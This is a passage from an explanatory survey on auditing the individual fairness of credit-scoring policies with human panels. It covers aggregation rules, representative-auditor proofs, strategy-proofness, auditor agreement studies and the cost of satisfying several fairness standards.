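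The bank needs tolerance answers to get close to the smallest possible change, and in this family the number it needs grows with the square of the number of people. As more people share the range from 0 to 1, the gaps between neighbours shrink, so the bank has to measure the tolerance more precisely. Going from 11 applicants to 101 makes the gaps ten times smaller, and making an average of noisy answers ten times as precise takes about a hundred times as many answers. Shah proves that no method can avoid this growth if the chance that a judge accepts a gap follows an S-shaped curve of fixed steepness.

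Real applicants are unlikely to form such a neat pattern, and the factor of two depends on the limit on the tolerance. If the true tolerance were 0.24, changing each score by 0.005 would be enough, and giving both people the same score would change each score by 25 times the necessary amount.

### Choosing a format for an audit

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to rate or to compare and tested which format produced better fairness judgements. Shah collected both similarity and tolerance answers, but used them for different purposes and did not test one format against the other. The case for comparisons therefore rests on evidence from other tasks, such as judging circles, captions and legal documents.

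Comparisons suit the search for people who deserve similar treatment, because that search only requires ranking people by similarity. If a regulator wants a distance measure that also covers applicants no judge has seen, she needs some numerical judgements as well. Existing ratings are a convenient starting point, but she should check what the raters were asked. If they were asked to predict repayment, a distance learned from their ratings may reproduce the bank's own standard.

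An auditor can decide whether a pair is a violation without naming a number. The bank can show her both files and a score gap and ask whether the gap is acceptable. If she accepts 0.25 and rejects 0.5, her limit lies between them, and the next question can be about 0.375. Starting from the full range of 0 to 1, five consistent answers narrow the limit to an interval of about 0.03. This limit combines her distance and the slack, which is all the bank needs to check the pair. But the answers apply only to that pair, so the method is best for cases that a search has already singled out.

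Some group audits need only comparisons. *Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test whether a system has equal error rates across groups by using judgements such as which of two applicants is the better borrower. Suppose a bank approves 80% of good borrowers and refuses 70% of bad ones. If it decides each case independently, it will approve the good borrower and refuse the bad one in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs. If it approves only 60% of good borrowers from Westside, that figure falls to 42% for pairs in which the good borrower lives there. Xi and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, if the percentage is the same for every combination of groups, the error rates are equal too. Their test needs twice as many pairs as a conventional test needs individual labels. It would show that the bank makes more mistakes about people from Westside, but not whether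 Ben's score is too far below Ana's.

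## How are the reports of several auditors combined?

A bank that asks five auditors about the same two applicants may get different answers, but the software that corrects its policy needs one verdict. Suppose Ella has a score of 0.70 and Frank a score of 0.40, so the gap is 0.30, and the slack, alpha, is 0.05. Each auditor objects if the gap is larger than her own distance plus the slack:

| Auditor | Her distance between Ella and Frank | Largest gap she accepts | Does she object to 0.30? |
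|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.35 | No |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | No |

The bank sees only the last column, because the auditors probably couldn't state their distances. An *aggregation rule* turns the three objections and two acceptances into a verdict.

### Counting objections

Bechavod records each auditor's answers in an *objection matrix*, a table with a row and a column for every applicant. The entry in Ella's row and Frank's column is 1 if the auditor thinks that Ella's score is too far above Frank's, and 0 otherwise. The entry in Frank's row and Ella's column is always 0, because Frank has the lower score. The auditor therefore gives one yes-or-no answer per pair. For 20 applicants, that is 190 answers, although the table has 400 entries.

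The simplest rule counts the objections to each pair. Under the rule of Bechavod and Roth, a pair is a violation if

(number of auditors who object) / (number of auditors) ≥ gamma.

This gamma is the share of the panel that must object for a pair to count as a violation, and it is unrelated to the allowance γ that Jung and colleagues use. If gamma is 0.6, three of the five auditors must object, so Ella and Frank are a violation. If gamma is 0.8, four must object, so they are not a violation. At 0.2 or below, one objection is enough, and at 1 the panel must be unanimous. Gamma must be above 0, because at 0 every pair would be a violation, even two people with equal scores.

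Bechavod and Roth point out that the bank can try different values of gamma without asking the auditors anything new. Three objections from five auditors count as a violation for every gamma up to 0.6. Changing alpha may require asking the auditors again, because one who accepted a gap with a slack of 0.05 might object to it with a slack of 0.01.

The auditors' old answers also apply only to the scores they saw. If a lower gamma leads the bank to raise Frank's score to 0.50, those answers don't show whether Auditor 3 would accept the new gap of 0.20.

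### Monotone rules

A panel may want a rule that treats its members differently, for example one where a specialist's objection is always enough to report a violation. Bechavod allows any rule that meets two conditions. The verdict on a pair must depend only on the auditors' answers about that pair, in the same way for every pair. The rule must also be *monotone*, which means an extra objection can never cancel a reported violation.

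A rule that reports a violation when exactly one auditor objects is not monotone. If the gap between Ella and Frank were 0.12, only Auditor 1 would object, and the rule would report a violation. If the bank then lowered Frank's score until the gap was 0.20, Auditor 2 would object as well, and the rule would no longer report a violation, so the bank could remove the violation by treating Frank worse.

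Five auditors can answer in 32 combinations, and there are 7,581 monotone rules for assigning a verdict to each combination. Only five of these rules are thresholds, which report a violation when at least a set number of auditors, from one to five, object. Bechavod gives an example of a non-threshold rule, which reports a violation if one particular auditor objects or if any four of the five do.

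### Why a panel acts like one auditor

Bechavod proves that on any given pair, a panel with a monotone rule behaves like a single auditor. Bechavod and Roth had already proved this for thresholds. The proof has four steps:

1. Rank the auditors by their distances for the pair, from the strictest, who has the smallest distance, to the most lenient. For Ella and Frank, the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.
2. Imagine the gap growing from 0. The auditors begin to object in that order, so Auditor 3 never objects unless Auditors 1 and 2 do. Only six of the 32 combinations can occur, from no objections through the strictest auditor alone to all five.
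3. Each of these combinations adds an objection to the one before. Under a monotone rule, once one of them produces a violation, all the later ones do too. The verdict therefore changes at most once as the gap grows.
4. The auditor whose objection changes the verdict is the *representative auditor*. The panel reports a violation whenever she objects and never when she doesn't.

Under the 3-of-5 rule, the representative for Ella and Frank is Auditor 3, who accepts gaps of up to 0.25, so a gap of 0.30 is a violation. Under the 4-of-5 rule, the representative is Auditor 4, who accepts gaps of up to 0.35, so the same gap is not a violation.

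Suppose a violation requires an objection from Auditor 5 or from any four auditors. Auditor 5 is the most lenient on this pair, so she objects only if the other four do too. Her power to establish a violation alone therefore makes no difference here, and the representative is again Auditor 4.

Two rules ignore the panel, one by never reporting a violation and the other by always reporting one. Bechavod represents each with an imaginary auditor. The first auditor puts every two people at distance 1 and never objects. The second puts every two people at distance 0, but it doesn't match its rule exactly, because it still accepts gaps no larger than alpha. The result therefore fails for the rule that always reports a violation, though no policy could satisfy that rule anyway.

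The representative does not depend on the bank's scores, so the panel has one fixed limit for Ella and Frank whatever policy the bank uses. A learning algorithm designed for a single auditor can therefore work with a panel, even if nobody knows who the representative is.

This argument assumes that each auditor has a fixed limit for the pair. Real people may not, as the inconsistent crowd workers in Telukunta and Nadendla's data suggest. If Auditor 1 happens to accept a gap that Auditor 3 rejects, step 2 no longer holds and the panel may not act like any one of its members.

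### The representative changes from pair to pair

An auditor who is lenient about one pair may be strict about another. Suppose Ella and Frank differ mainly in how long they have held their jobs, which matters a great deal to Auditor 5. A third applicant, Grace, has a score of 0.50 and differs from Ella mainly in being self-employed, which Auditor 5 considers almost irrelevant. For Ella and Grace, the five auditors' distances are 0.30, 0.25, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, so Auditor 5 is now the strictest. The three rules give these results:

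| Rule | Ella and Frank, gap 0.30 | Ella and Grace, gap 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five object | Auditor 3, limit 0.25: violation | Auditor 2, limit 0.30: no violation |
| Four of five object | Auditor 4, limit 0.35: no violation | Auditor 1, limit 0.35: no violation |
| Auditor 5 objects, or any four do | Auditor 4, limit 0.35: no violation | Auditor 5, limit 0.10: violation |

The bank therefore can't save money by finding the representative once and sending the other four home.

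A panel can also be less consistent than its members, because the auditor who represents it can change from pair to pair. Suppose two auditors judge Ana, Ben and Carla. One puts Ana and Ben 0.1 apart, Ben and Carla 0.4 apart, and Ana and Carla 0.5 apart. The other swaps the first two figures. Both auditors' distances satisfy the triangle inequality. If one objection is enough, the panel's distance for each pair is the smaller of the two, which gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The distance from Ana to Carla through Ben is then 0.2, less than the direct distance of 0.5, so the panel's distances violate the triangle inequality and are not a metric.

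Ilvento also suggests taking the smallest distance when arbiters disagree slightly. Her method for estimating distances from a reference person needs the triangle inequality, which the smallest distances can violate, so it should run separately on each arbiter's answers before the results are merged. Requiring unanimity preserves the triangle inequality because it amounts to taking the largest distance for each pair, and the largest of several metrics is always a metric. Bechavod's method doesn't require the triangle inequality, so it works with any of these panels.

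### Objections that never surface

In the earlier work of Bechavod, Jung and Wu, a single auditor had to name only one unfair pair per round. On a panel, this shortcut can hide a violation that every auditor sees. Suppose all five auditors object to the same pair among 20 applicants, and each also objects to nine other pairs that nobody else minds. If each auditor names one of her ten pairs at random, the chance that at least three name the shared pair, as a 3-of-5 rule requires to report it, is less than 1%. There is a 59% chance that nobody names it, in which case the bank receives five different pairs with one objection each.

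Bechavod compares this to Condorcet's paradox, in which one majority prefers A to B, another majority prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. The comparison is loose, because complete answers would solve the panel's problem but would not remove Condorcet's cycle.

Bechavod therefore requires full objection matrices from most panels. Five auditors judging every pair give 950 answers for 20 applicants and 24,750 for 100. However, an auditor whose objection alone is enough for a violation can stop at the first pair she objects to, because her colleagues' answers cannot change the result. Bechavod and Roth's paper is less clear about how many answers auditors must give. It describes auditors who each report one pair, but its threshold rule counts every pair to which they would object.

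A bank could reduce the work by asking the auditors in stages. Suppose a pair counts as a violation when at least three of the five auditors object to it. At most two auditors then accept a violating pair, so any group of three includes someone who objects. Three auditors can go through all 190 pairs, and the other two need to see only the pairs to which at least one of the three objected. If there are 20 such pairs, the panel gives 610 answers instead of 950. Under a unanimity rule, one auditor can go first and the others check only the pairs to which she objected. The later auditors may guess that a colleague has objected, so the bank would have to mix in other pairs to avoid influencing them.

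Software can also remove every pair whose scores differ by no more than alpha. No auditor can object to these pairs, because distances are never negative.

### How strongly someone objects

The gap between Ella and Frank exceeds Auditor 1's limit by 0.20 and Auditor 3's limit by only 0.05, but the two auditors' votes count equally. The 3-of-5 rule also gives the same verdict whether the gap is 0.26 or 0.90.

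The weighted average used by Jung and colleagues accounts for the size of the gap. It multiplies the share of judges who object by the gap's excess over the allowance. With an allowance of 0.05, a gap of 0.30 to which three of five judges object counts for 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and so does a gap of 0.80 to which only one objects (0.2 × 0.75). One judge's objection always counts, even if the others disagree, but averaging can also leave in place a gap that every judge rejects.

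Another option is to ask the auditors for their distances and take the average, which is 0.23 for Ella and Frank. With the slack, the limit is 0.28, so the gap of 0.30 is a violation. But averaging gives auditors a reason to exaggerate. If Auditor 5, who sees no violation, reported a distance of 1 instead of 0.50, the average would rise to 0.33 and the pair would pass. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the panel's distance is the median, 0.20, which the same exaggeration would not change.

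This is an instance of a result about voting that Hervé Moulin proved and that *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) extends. The voters choose a point on a line. Each has a favourite point and likes the outcome less the further it moves from that point in either direction. If the group takes the median of the votes, no voter can gain by misstating her favourite, even if the group first adds some fixed votes, called *phantoms*.

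Adding phantom auditors at the ends of the scale makes the median reproduce the other thresholds. For example, with two phantom auditors at a distance of 1, the panel's distances are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 1 and 1. The median is then Auditor 4's distance, 0.30, which is also the result under the 4-of-5 rule. Bechavod's two imaginary auditors are phantoms of this kind.

Phantoms can also lie between the ends. Jennings and colleagues show that spreading them evenly is the best strategy-proof choice if every favourite point is equally likely and the group measures dissatisfaction by squared distance. For five auditors, the phantoms would be at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With a slack of 0.05, a gap of 0.30 would then need four objections but a gap of 0.80 only two, so larger gaps would be easier to challenge. The auditors would still answer yes or no. Jennings and colleagues write about voting,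 and nobody seems to have tried such a rule in a fairness audit.

### False reports

Yes-or-no votes have a similar protection against tactical answers. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, study groups that vote on whether to accept various statements. They call a rule manipulable if someone who disagrees with the group about a statement can change the group's verdict to match her view by voting dishonestly. They prove that a rule is not manipulable if the verdict on each statement depends only on the votes on that statement and extra support never reverses an acceptance. These are essentially Bechavod's two conditions.

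The "exactly one objects" rule shows what can go wrong otherwise. If the gap between Ella and Frank is 0.20, Auditors 1 and 2 both object, so the rule reports no violation. Auditor 2 wants a violation reported, and she can get one by pretending to accept the gap, because then only Auditor 1 objects.

A panel can lose this protection by voting on reasons instead of verdicts. Dietrich and List's example is a committee that grants tenure to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. Auditors would face the same problem if the bank asked them separately whether two applicants are similar and whether the gap is too large for similar people:

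| Auditor | Are they similar? | Is the gap too large for similar people? | Is it a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority answers yes to each question, so the pair counts as a violation, even though two of the three auditors see no violation. The third auditor could prevent this result by falsely answering no to the second question. If the panel votes directly on whether the pair is a violation, she has no reason to lie, but the bank gets a verdict without an agreed reason, which makes the verdict harder to contest.

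None of these results helps against an auditor who doesn't want her honest opinion to prevail. If the bank pays Auditor 3 to accept the gap between Ella and Frank, the objections fall to two and the pair passes under the 3-of-5 rule. When the honest auditors agree, the same rule gives their verdict even if two of the five are dishonest. A single dishonest auditor can invent a violation if one objection is enough, or block the finding of a real one if all five must object.

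Pooling auditors' data can be riskier than pooling their votes, because a dishonest auditor on a voting panel can change only one vote per pair. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), 20 auditors each test a language model on their own data and add up their counts to estimate the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The estimate is accurate if all the auditors are honest but "extremely fragile otherwise", and standard methods for limiting the influence of bad data do not solve the problem.

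### Weighting auditors by reliability

A threshold gives every auditor one vote, regardless of how good her judgement is. Researchers sometimes give more weight to reliable workers when they combine labels from crowd workers. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) uses three standard methods. Majority vote weights all workers equally. A Bayesian method calculates each worker's error rates by comparing her answers with known correct ones. The Dawid-Skene model estimates the error rates without known correct answers, by alternating between estimating the correct answers and estimating how often each worker gives them.

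In the simplest version of the Bayesian method, a worker who is right with probability p gets the weight ln(p/(1 − p)). This is the best weight if the workers' errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand. A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4. If Auditors 4 and 5 were right 90% of the time and the others 60%, the two acceptances would weigh 4.4 and the three objections 1.2, so Ella and Frank would pass.

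Such a rule is monotone as long as no weight is negative. But an auditor who seems to be right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so her objection counts as evidence that the pair is fair.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody has the correct answers about which pairs are unfair. In Bechavod's model, each auditor applies her own standard without error, and auditors disagree because their standards differ. The Dawid-Skene model would treat much of that disagreement as error. If only one auditor knows that an applicant's year out of work was due to illness, she may look unreliable because she keeps disagreeing with the others.

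The word "fair" in the 2026 paper's title means that groups receive favourable labels at equal rates, and the labels themselves need not concern fairness. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (Telukunta, Rao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to combining judgements of fairness. The researchers asked members of the public to rate, from 1 to 7, the fairness of software that predicts whether a patient will be offered and accept a donor's kidney. Participants saw data on ten donors, each with ten potential recipients. The researchers recruited 85 people and kept the answers of 75.

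They assumed that each participant gives some weight to each of several group fairness measures. Their algorithm looks for the single set of weights that predicts everybody's ratings with the smallest average squared error. All 75 people count equally, so the result is a compromise between their views, and careful raters have no more influence than careless ones. The participants judged the software as a whole and did not compare pairs of patients. Nobody appears to have tested weighting raters by reliability when combining judgements about unfair pairs.

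A panel could instead give an auditor more weight on the cases she knows best. Ilvento suggests that arbiters with expertise in different groups of people may need more elaborate ways of merging their opinions. Bechavod's conditions require the same rule for every pair, which rules out such weighting. But the proof of the representative-auditor result deals with each pair separately, so it would still work if a specialist in self-employed borrowers had the decisive vote on pairs like Ella and Grace, as long as the rule for each pair was monotone.

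### Who chooses the panel and the rule

Replacing one auditor can change the verdict. If Auditor 1 is replaced by someone who puts the distance between Ella and Frank at 0.40, the median distance rises from 0.20 to 0.30. Their gap is then no longer a violation under the 3-of-5 rule, although the other four auditors haven't changed their judgements. A bank that chooses its own panel can therefore get this result without influencing any auditor.

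Bechavod and Roth's guarantees give no guidance on choosing a panel. They concern only how well the learner satisfies whatever panel it faces, so they hold even if an opponent picks the auditors in every round. If three of five auditors share a prejudice against Westside, the 3-of-5 rule will enforce their view. A lower gamma would let the other two protect Westside applicants, but it would also let any two prejudiced auditors impose constraints.

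Bechavod and Roth present gamma as a way to explore different balances between accuracy and fairness. Trying different values is useful for research but risky in an audit, because a bank could keep the one that costs it least. A regulator could prevent this by fixing gamma before the auditors report.

When arbiters disagree strongly, as Auditors 1 and 5 do about Ella and Frank, Ilvento recommends that they discuss the case, perhaps with outsiders, rather than settling it by a rule. One of them may know more about lending, or may have seen a file with an error in it. Society may also have no settled view of which borrowers are alike, in which case she suggests that a fair procedure may be a better aim than fair outcomes. She expects people to agree more easily about a specific pair than about a general principle. She also proposes keeping each arbiter's judgements separate until the final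 merger, so that an organisation can add or replace an arbiter without starting again.

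## How far do auditors agree, and what does it cost to satisfy them all?

In the few studies that measured agreement about individual fairness, people agreed more often than they would by chance but still disagreed about a large share of pairs, so a panel's membership and voting rule can matter. When auditors disagree, a bank can follow one side or try to satisfy everybody, but satisfying everybody may require much larger changes to its scores than satisfying any one auditor.

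### Two studies with COMPAS defendants

Shah measured agreement on both similarity and tolerance. In the similarity study, ten annotators judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of White defendants from the COMPAS records, deciding whether a risk-assessment system should treat the two people in each pair similarly. The profile cards showed age, sex, charge and criminal history but not race, although a heading named the population.

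Shah reports agreement as *Fleiss' kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen annotators give the same answer about a pair. Chance agreement is that probability if they answered at random, with the same overall shares of yes and no. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

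Suppose auditors each object to half of all pairs, so chance agreement is 50%. If they agree on 75% of pairs, kappa is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If they each object to only 10% of pairs, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and they must agree on 91% to reach the same kappa. When objections are rare, auditors can agree on most pairs and still seldom object to the same ones.

Kappa was 0.549 for the Black defendants and 0.512 for the White defendants. Shah does not give the overall shares of yes and no answers, but with two possible answers these kappas imply that two annotators agreed on at least 77% and 76% of pairs, respectively.

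For the tolerance study, Shah recruited 30 Black and 30 White respondents online. Each judged 200 pairs of defendants from their own racial group, which gave 12,000 answers. All the pairs counted as similar under a distance Shah had fitted to answers from the first study. Respondents saw both profiles, both risk scores and the gap between the scores, and said whether the gap was acceptable.

| | Black respondents | White respondents |
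|---|---|---|
| Share of gaps accepted | 42% | 50% |
| Median gap that a respondent accepts half the time | 0.039 | 0.063 |
| Median cutoff below which a respondent accepts at least 90% of gaps | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| Range of the middle half of those cutoffs | 0.020 to 0.100 | 0.035 to 0.178 |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.43 |

These kappas mean that two respondents in the same group agreed on a little over 70% of pairs. Agreement was probably lower on the hard cases, because Shah included gaps of five sizes, and most people would agree about the smallest and the largest. Most respondents were strict, and the gap of 0.4 between Ana and Ben is about six times the larger median.

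The difference between the median 90% cutoffs is too uncertain to show that White respondents tolerate larger gaps than Black respondents. Its 95% interval runs from −0.035 to 0.075, so there may be no difference, or Black respondents may tolerate larger gaps. Two significance tests on those cutoffs gave p-values of 0.10 and 0.14, and a test on the half-the-time limits gave a borderline 0.05.

Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the two groups judged different defendants and Shah had selected the pairs with a different similarity distance for each population. White respondents might have accepted larger gaps because the paired White defendants were less alike. Finding out would require both groups to judge the same pairs.

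### Agreement in other studies

In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 234 people 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The two defendants in a pair had similar criminal histories, but a model had labelled one low-risk and the other high-risk. Some participants saw only the criminal histories, and others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. The groups called the different labels fair in 54% to 58% of their answers, with no statistically significant difference between groups.

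An almost even split overall could occur even if everyone agreed on every pair, calling eight fair and six unfair. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the answers pair by pair or calculate a kappa. They also paid bonuses meant to keep answers in line with common sense, which may have led some participants to guess the popular answer.

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) measured how much people disagreed about each of 1,500 pairs of online comments. The comments in a pair differed mainly in the group they mentioned, such as one religion instead of another. The study asked 1,000 people, and at least ten judged each pair. They could answer that deleting only one comment would be unfair, that one particular comment deserved deletion more, or that a moderator could justifiably delete either one alone. For the median pair, two randomly drawn answers differed 56% of the time.

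That is more disagreement than Shah found, but people chose from four answers, counting each comment separately, and Lerner and colleagues had picked the most contentious pairs from an earlier collection. The median disagreement in that collection was only 20%.

Education and politics were only weakly related to people's answers. The odds of allowing different treatment were 0.79 times as high for someone with a high-school education as for someone with a bachelor's degree. If 30% of the graduates' answers allowed it, about 25% of the high-school group's would. Most of the disagreement was therefore within such groups, so a panel with one member from each could easily miss it.

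Two studies of credit decisions asked lay people to set their own tolerances for a whole model. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 participants chose the lowest score they would accept on a measure of individual fairness. Their choices ranged from 70% to 100%, and four insisted on 100%. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) gave 26 people a similar task. Some wanted to know whether changing an applicant's age would change the decision, and they accepted an average deviation of 6% from a perfect result. These figures describe how often a model may fall short, so they cannot be compared with Shah's limits on the gap between two people.

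### Error, misunderstanding and values

Two auditors may disagree because one of them made a mistake, because they understood the question differently, or because they have different values. Kappa doesn't distinguish between these causes. To measure error, researchers have to ask the same person the same question again.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy questions and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones.

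One controversial question about which patient to choose divided the answers 53% to 47%, but on average each person gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Two answers from the same person therefore differed at most about a quarter of the time, while answers from two different people differed half the time. So at least half of the disagreement came from people who consistently held opposite views, rather than from uncertainty. Choosing a patient is like judging a score gap in that both are moral comparisons of two people from short profiles, though the tasks are not the same.

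For *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, one practitioner each from hiring, lending and medical triage checked the researchers' difficulty labels for 48 fictitious cases. They agreed with 83% of the labels overall but only 67% in triage. The triage expert explained that triage ranks patients by priority and does not reject anyone, so the researchers were wrong to treat low urgency as a refusal. The lending expert objected to one label because nobody could decide that case without more information, such as the business's cash flow. The experts were not judging fairness, but auditors could disagree for the same reasons.

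People may also rely on different facts when they decide who is alike. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, showed 149 people how defendants' arrests or households' incomes had changed over four years. Participants' ratings of overall similarity correlated more strongly with the trend than with the total (0.71 versus 0.50 for arrests, and 0.79 versus 0.65 for income). But one participant considered two defendants similar because both had a rising number of arrests, despite different totals, while another judged two households dissimilar because of their total income. Whoever writes the instructions could specify which figure everyone should use, but would have to decide whether recent improvement should count for more than the whole record.

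Values are hard to separate from beliefs about facts. In the Maryland study, 66 of the participants' explanations mentioned age. In most of these, participants defended a higher risk label for the younger defendant, for example because young people are less mature. In others, they argued that the labels were unfair because an older defendant's conviction might be 20 years old. Evidence could show how well age predicts crime, but not whether a person's youth should count against them.

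Combining several auditors' answers can reduce random error. Suppose five auditors share a view, but each gives the wrong answer 14% of the time, independently of the others. Their majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time. If they share a bias, however, adding more auditors only makes the biased verdict more stable. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) likewise says that combining "subjective and noisy" judgements from many users can improve them but cannot make them perfectly fair.

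Voting doesn't resolve a misunderstanding, because the auditors are answering different questions. The organisers have to reword the question and ask again. When auditors' values differ, a vote settles what the bank must do, but the result may depend on who happens to sit on the panel. If the public is divided 53% to 47%, a randomly chosen panel of five will side with the minority 44% of the time, and a panel of 101 will do so 27% of the time.

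### Should auditors discuss a pair or vote on it?

Ilvento regards disagreement between arbiters as useful and would worry about a system in which they never disagreed. When arbiters disagree strongly about a pair, Ilvento wants them to discuss it. They may disagree because of an error in a file or because they differ in expertise or values. These causes call for different responses, but a three-to-two vote doesn't show which one divided the panel.

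Discussion takes longer than voting, though, and may not produce agreement. In *EARN Fairness*, participants formed teams that had to agree on how to measure fairness. One team used majority votes to narrow the choice to two measures, then split three to three. After discussing their reasons, its members agreed to compare groups first and to use an individual measure if someone complained. In another team, everyone explained their preferences, but nobody changed their mind. A vote then failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result.

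The teams were arguing about general measures, and Ilvento expects people to agree more easily about particular cases. No published study seems to have tested that expectation with pairs of applicants.

Auditors can first vote privately on every pair, then discuss only the pairs they disagreed on, and then vote again. The private vote records each auditor's opinion before a confident colleague can influence it. If the discussion exposes an error or a misunderstanding, the auditors should disagree less in the second vote. If they still disagree because of their values, the panel has to apply its voting rule.

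*Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a way to apply one discussion to many cases. Software selects cases in which the uncertainty comes mainly from disagreement rather than ambiguity, and the group writes a guideline for each that also covers similar cases. In a loan audit, a guideline on how to count a year out of work could settle many pairs at once. But it would also reintroduce the general principles on which Ilvento expects less agreement.

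### The cost of meeting several standards

If auditors keep different standards, the bank can look for scores that satisfy every auditor. To measure how much this changes the scores, Shah uses *movement*, the largest change to anyone's score.

Suppose Hugo, Iris, Jack and Kate have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Under the bank's old standard, neighbours in this order may differ by at most 1/3, so the scores pass. One panel proposes an "outer" standard, which limits the gaps between Hugo and Iris and between Jack and Kate to 1/6. Another proposes a "middle" standard, which limits the gap between Iris and Jack to 1/6. The smallest movements are:

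| Standards to satisfy | Hugo | Iris | Jack | Kate | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Outer | 1/12 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 11/12 | 1/12 |
| Middle | 0 | 5/12 | 7/12 | 1 | 1/12 |
| Old and outer | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Outer and middle | 1/4 | 5/12 | 7/12 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

To meet either new standard alone, the bank has to move each person in a protected pair 1/12 towards the other. But meeting the outer standard this way widens the gap between Iris and Jack to 1/2, which breaks the old standard. To meet both, the bank must bring Hugo and Kate within 1/6 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 2/3 of each other. They start 1 apart, so each has to move by 1/6.

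Under both new standards, each of the three neighbouring gaps may be at most 1/6, so Hugo and Kate may be at most 1/2 apart, even though no panel asked for a limit on that gap. They must each move by 1/4, which is three times the cost of either new standard alone.

For a larger pool, suppose each standard alone requires a movement of at most m. No protected pair can then exceed its limit by more than 2m, because each person in it moves by at most m. A chain through n people has at most n − 1 pairs, so the people at its ends exceed their combined limit by at most 2m(n − 1). Each end can move half of that. Shah uses this argument to prove that satisfying all the standards costs at most

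(n − 1) × m,

and that some cases reach this bound. If the bank only has to keep an old standard that its scores already meet while adding one new one, the factor is at most n/2, rounded down.

No score ever has to move by more than 0.5, because giving everyone a score of 0.5 satisfies every standard. For 1,000 applicants, n − 1 is 999, and a factor that large can occur only if each standard alone requires a movement of about 0.0005 or less.

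### When the extra cost is smaller

The factor is smaller when no standard sets a very small limit. If every protected pair's limit is at least c, the factor is at most 1/c rounded up, minus 1, however many people are in the pool. Longer chains don't raise this maximum, because their limits add up to at least 1 and scores can't differ by more than 1. With Shah's median tolerances of 0.039 and 0.063 as c, the factor is at most 25 and 15 respectively. With a limit of 0.020, it could be as high as 49.

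Long chains form when each person resembles only their neighbours, so the people at the two ends must differ a great deal. If everyone's features lie within a limited range, the length of such chains is limited too. Shah proves that the limited range also caps the factor, provided that the standards cover every similar pair and use the same tolerance. With two features and distances of at most twice the similarity cutoff, the factor is at most 49.

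The cost also depends on how the standards are arranged. When the standards are known and the repairs are small, the worst-case cost is multiplied by exactly the number of separate stretches of new constraints along the shortest chain. In the example, the order outer, middle, outer has three new stretches and triples the cost. The order outer, old, outer has two and doubles it. If the bank keeps the old standard and adds only the middle one, there is one new stretch and the cost stays at 1/12. A bank can therefore calculate how badly a set of standards will conflict before choosing a policy.

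### One standard, several, or the strictest

A single majority standard gives the bank only one set of limits to meet, but it overrides many auditors. If the limit is the median tolerance, half the respondents will consider some permitted gaps too large. The minority may also be better informed.

The strictest standard applies the smallest limit any auditor sets for each pair. It protects every minority view, but it also lets one careless or prejudiced auditor impose limits on everybody. The extra burden of combining standards arises here too, because limits from different auditors link up into chains.

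Shah's training experiment gives some idea of the effect on accuracy. With a tolerance of 0.10 for both groups of defendants, a neural network predicted reoffending with 68.1% accuracy. Separate tolerances of 0.039 for Black defendants and 0.063 for White defendants reduced this to 67.2%, and 0.039 for both groups reduced it to 66.6%. The last two figures differ by about as much as results varied between runs. The network also used different features from those in the similarity study, so its distances were not exactly the ones the annotators' answers supported. The 0.039 tolerance is the lower of two medians, but a quarter of the Black respondents had 90% cutoffs of 0.020 or less, so satisfying every respondent would require much smaller gaps.

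Separate standards let each community set its own limits. But a gap of 0.05 would then be a violation in one community and acceptable in the other, and somebody has to decide who belongs to which. More seriously, standards written for pairs within a community do not limit differences between communities. A bank could give everyone in Eastside a score of 1 and everyone in Westside a score of 0 and still satisfy both standards, because neither covers a pair like Ana in Eastside and Ben in Westside.

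To protect Ben, the bank and its auditors must add a rule for pairs from different communities. Shah points out that choosing this rule is a further moral decision, which the two communities' separate answers do not settle. The new rule would also link the two sets of limits, so a strict limit in Westside could force changes to scores in Eastside.

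## What can complaints from affected people establish?

A panel judges pairs of people, whereas an applicant like Ben sees only his own case, so he can complain but cannot report a pair. He may not suspect anything is wrong. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* points out that some people pay more or get worse service than others without realising it.

A panel member who checks a pair of borrowers and doesn't object accepts the difference in their treatment, but a borrower who doesn't complain may be satisfied, too busy, or unaware that he could. Some complaints are also mistaken, since a borrower whom the bank refused for good reason may feel just as wronged as one it treated unfairly.

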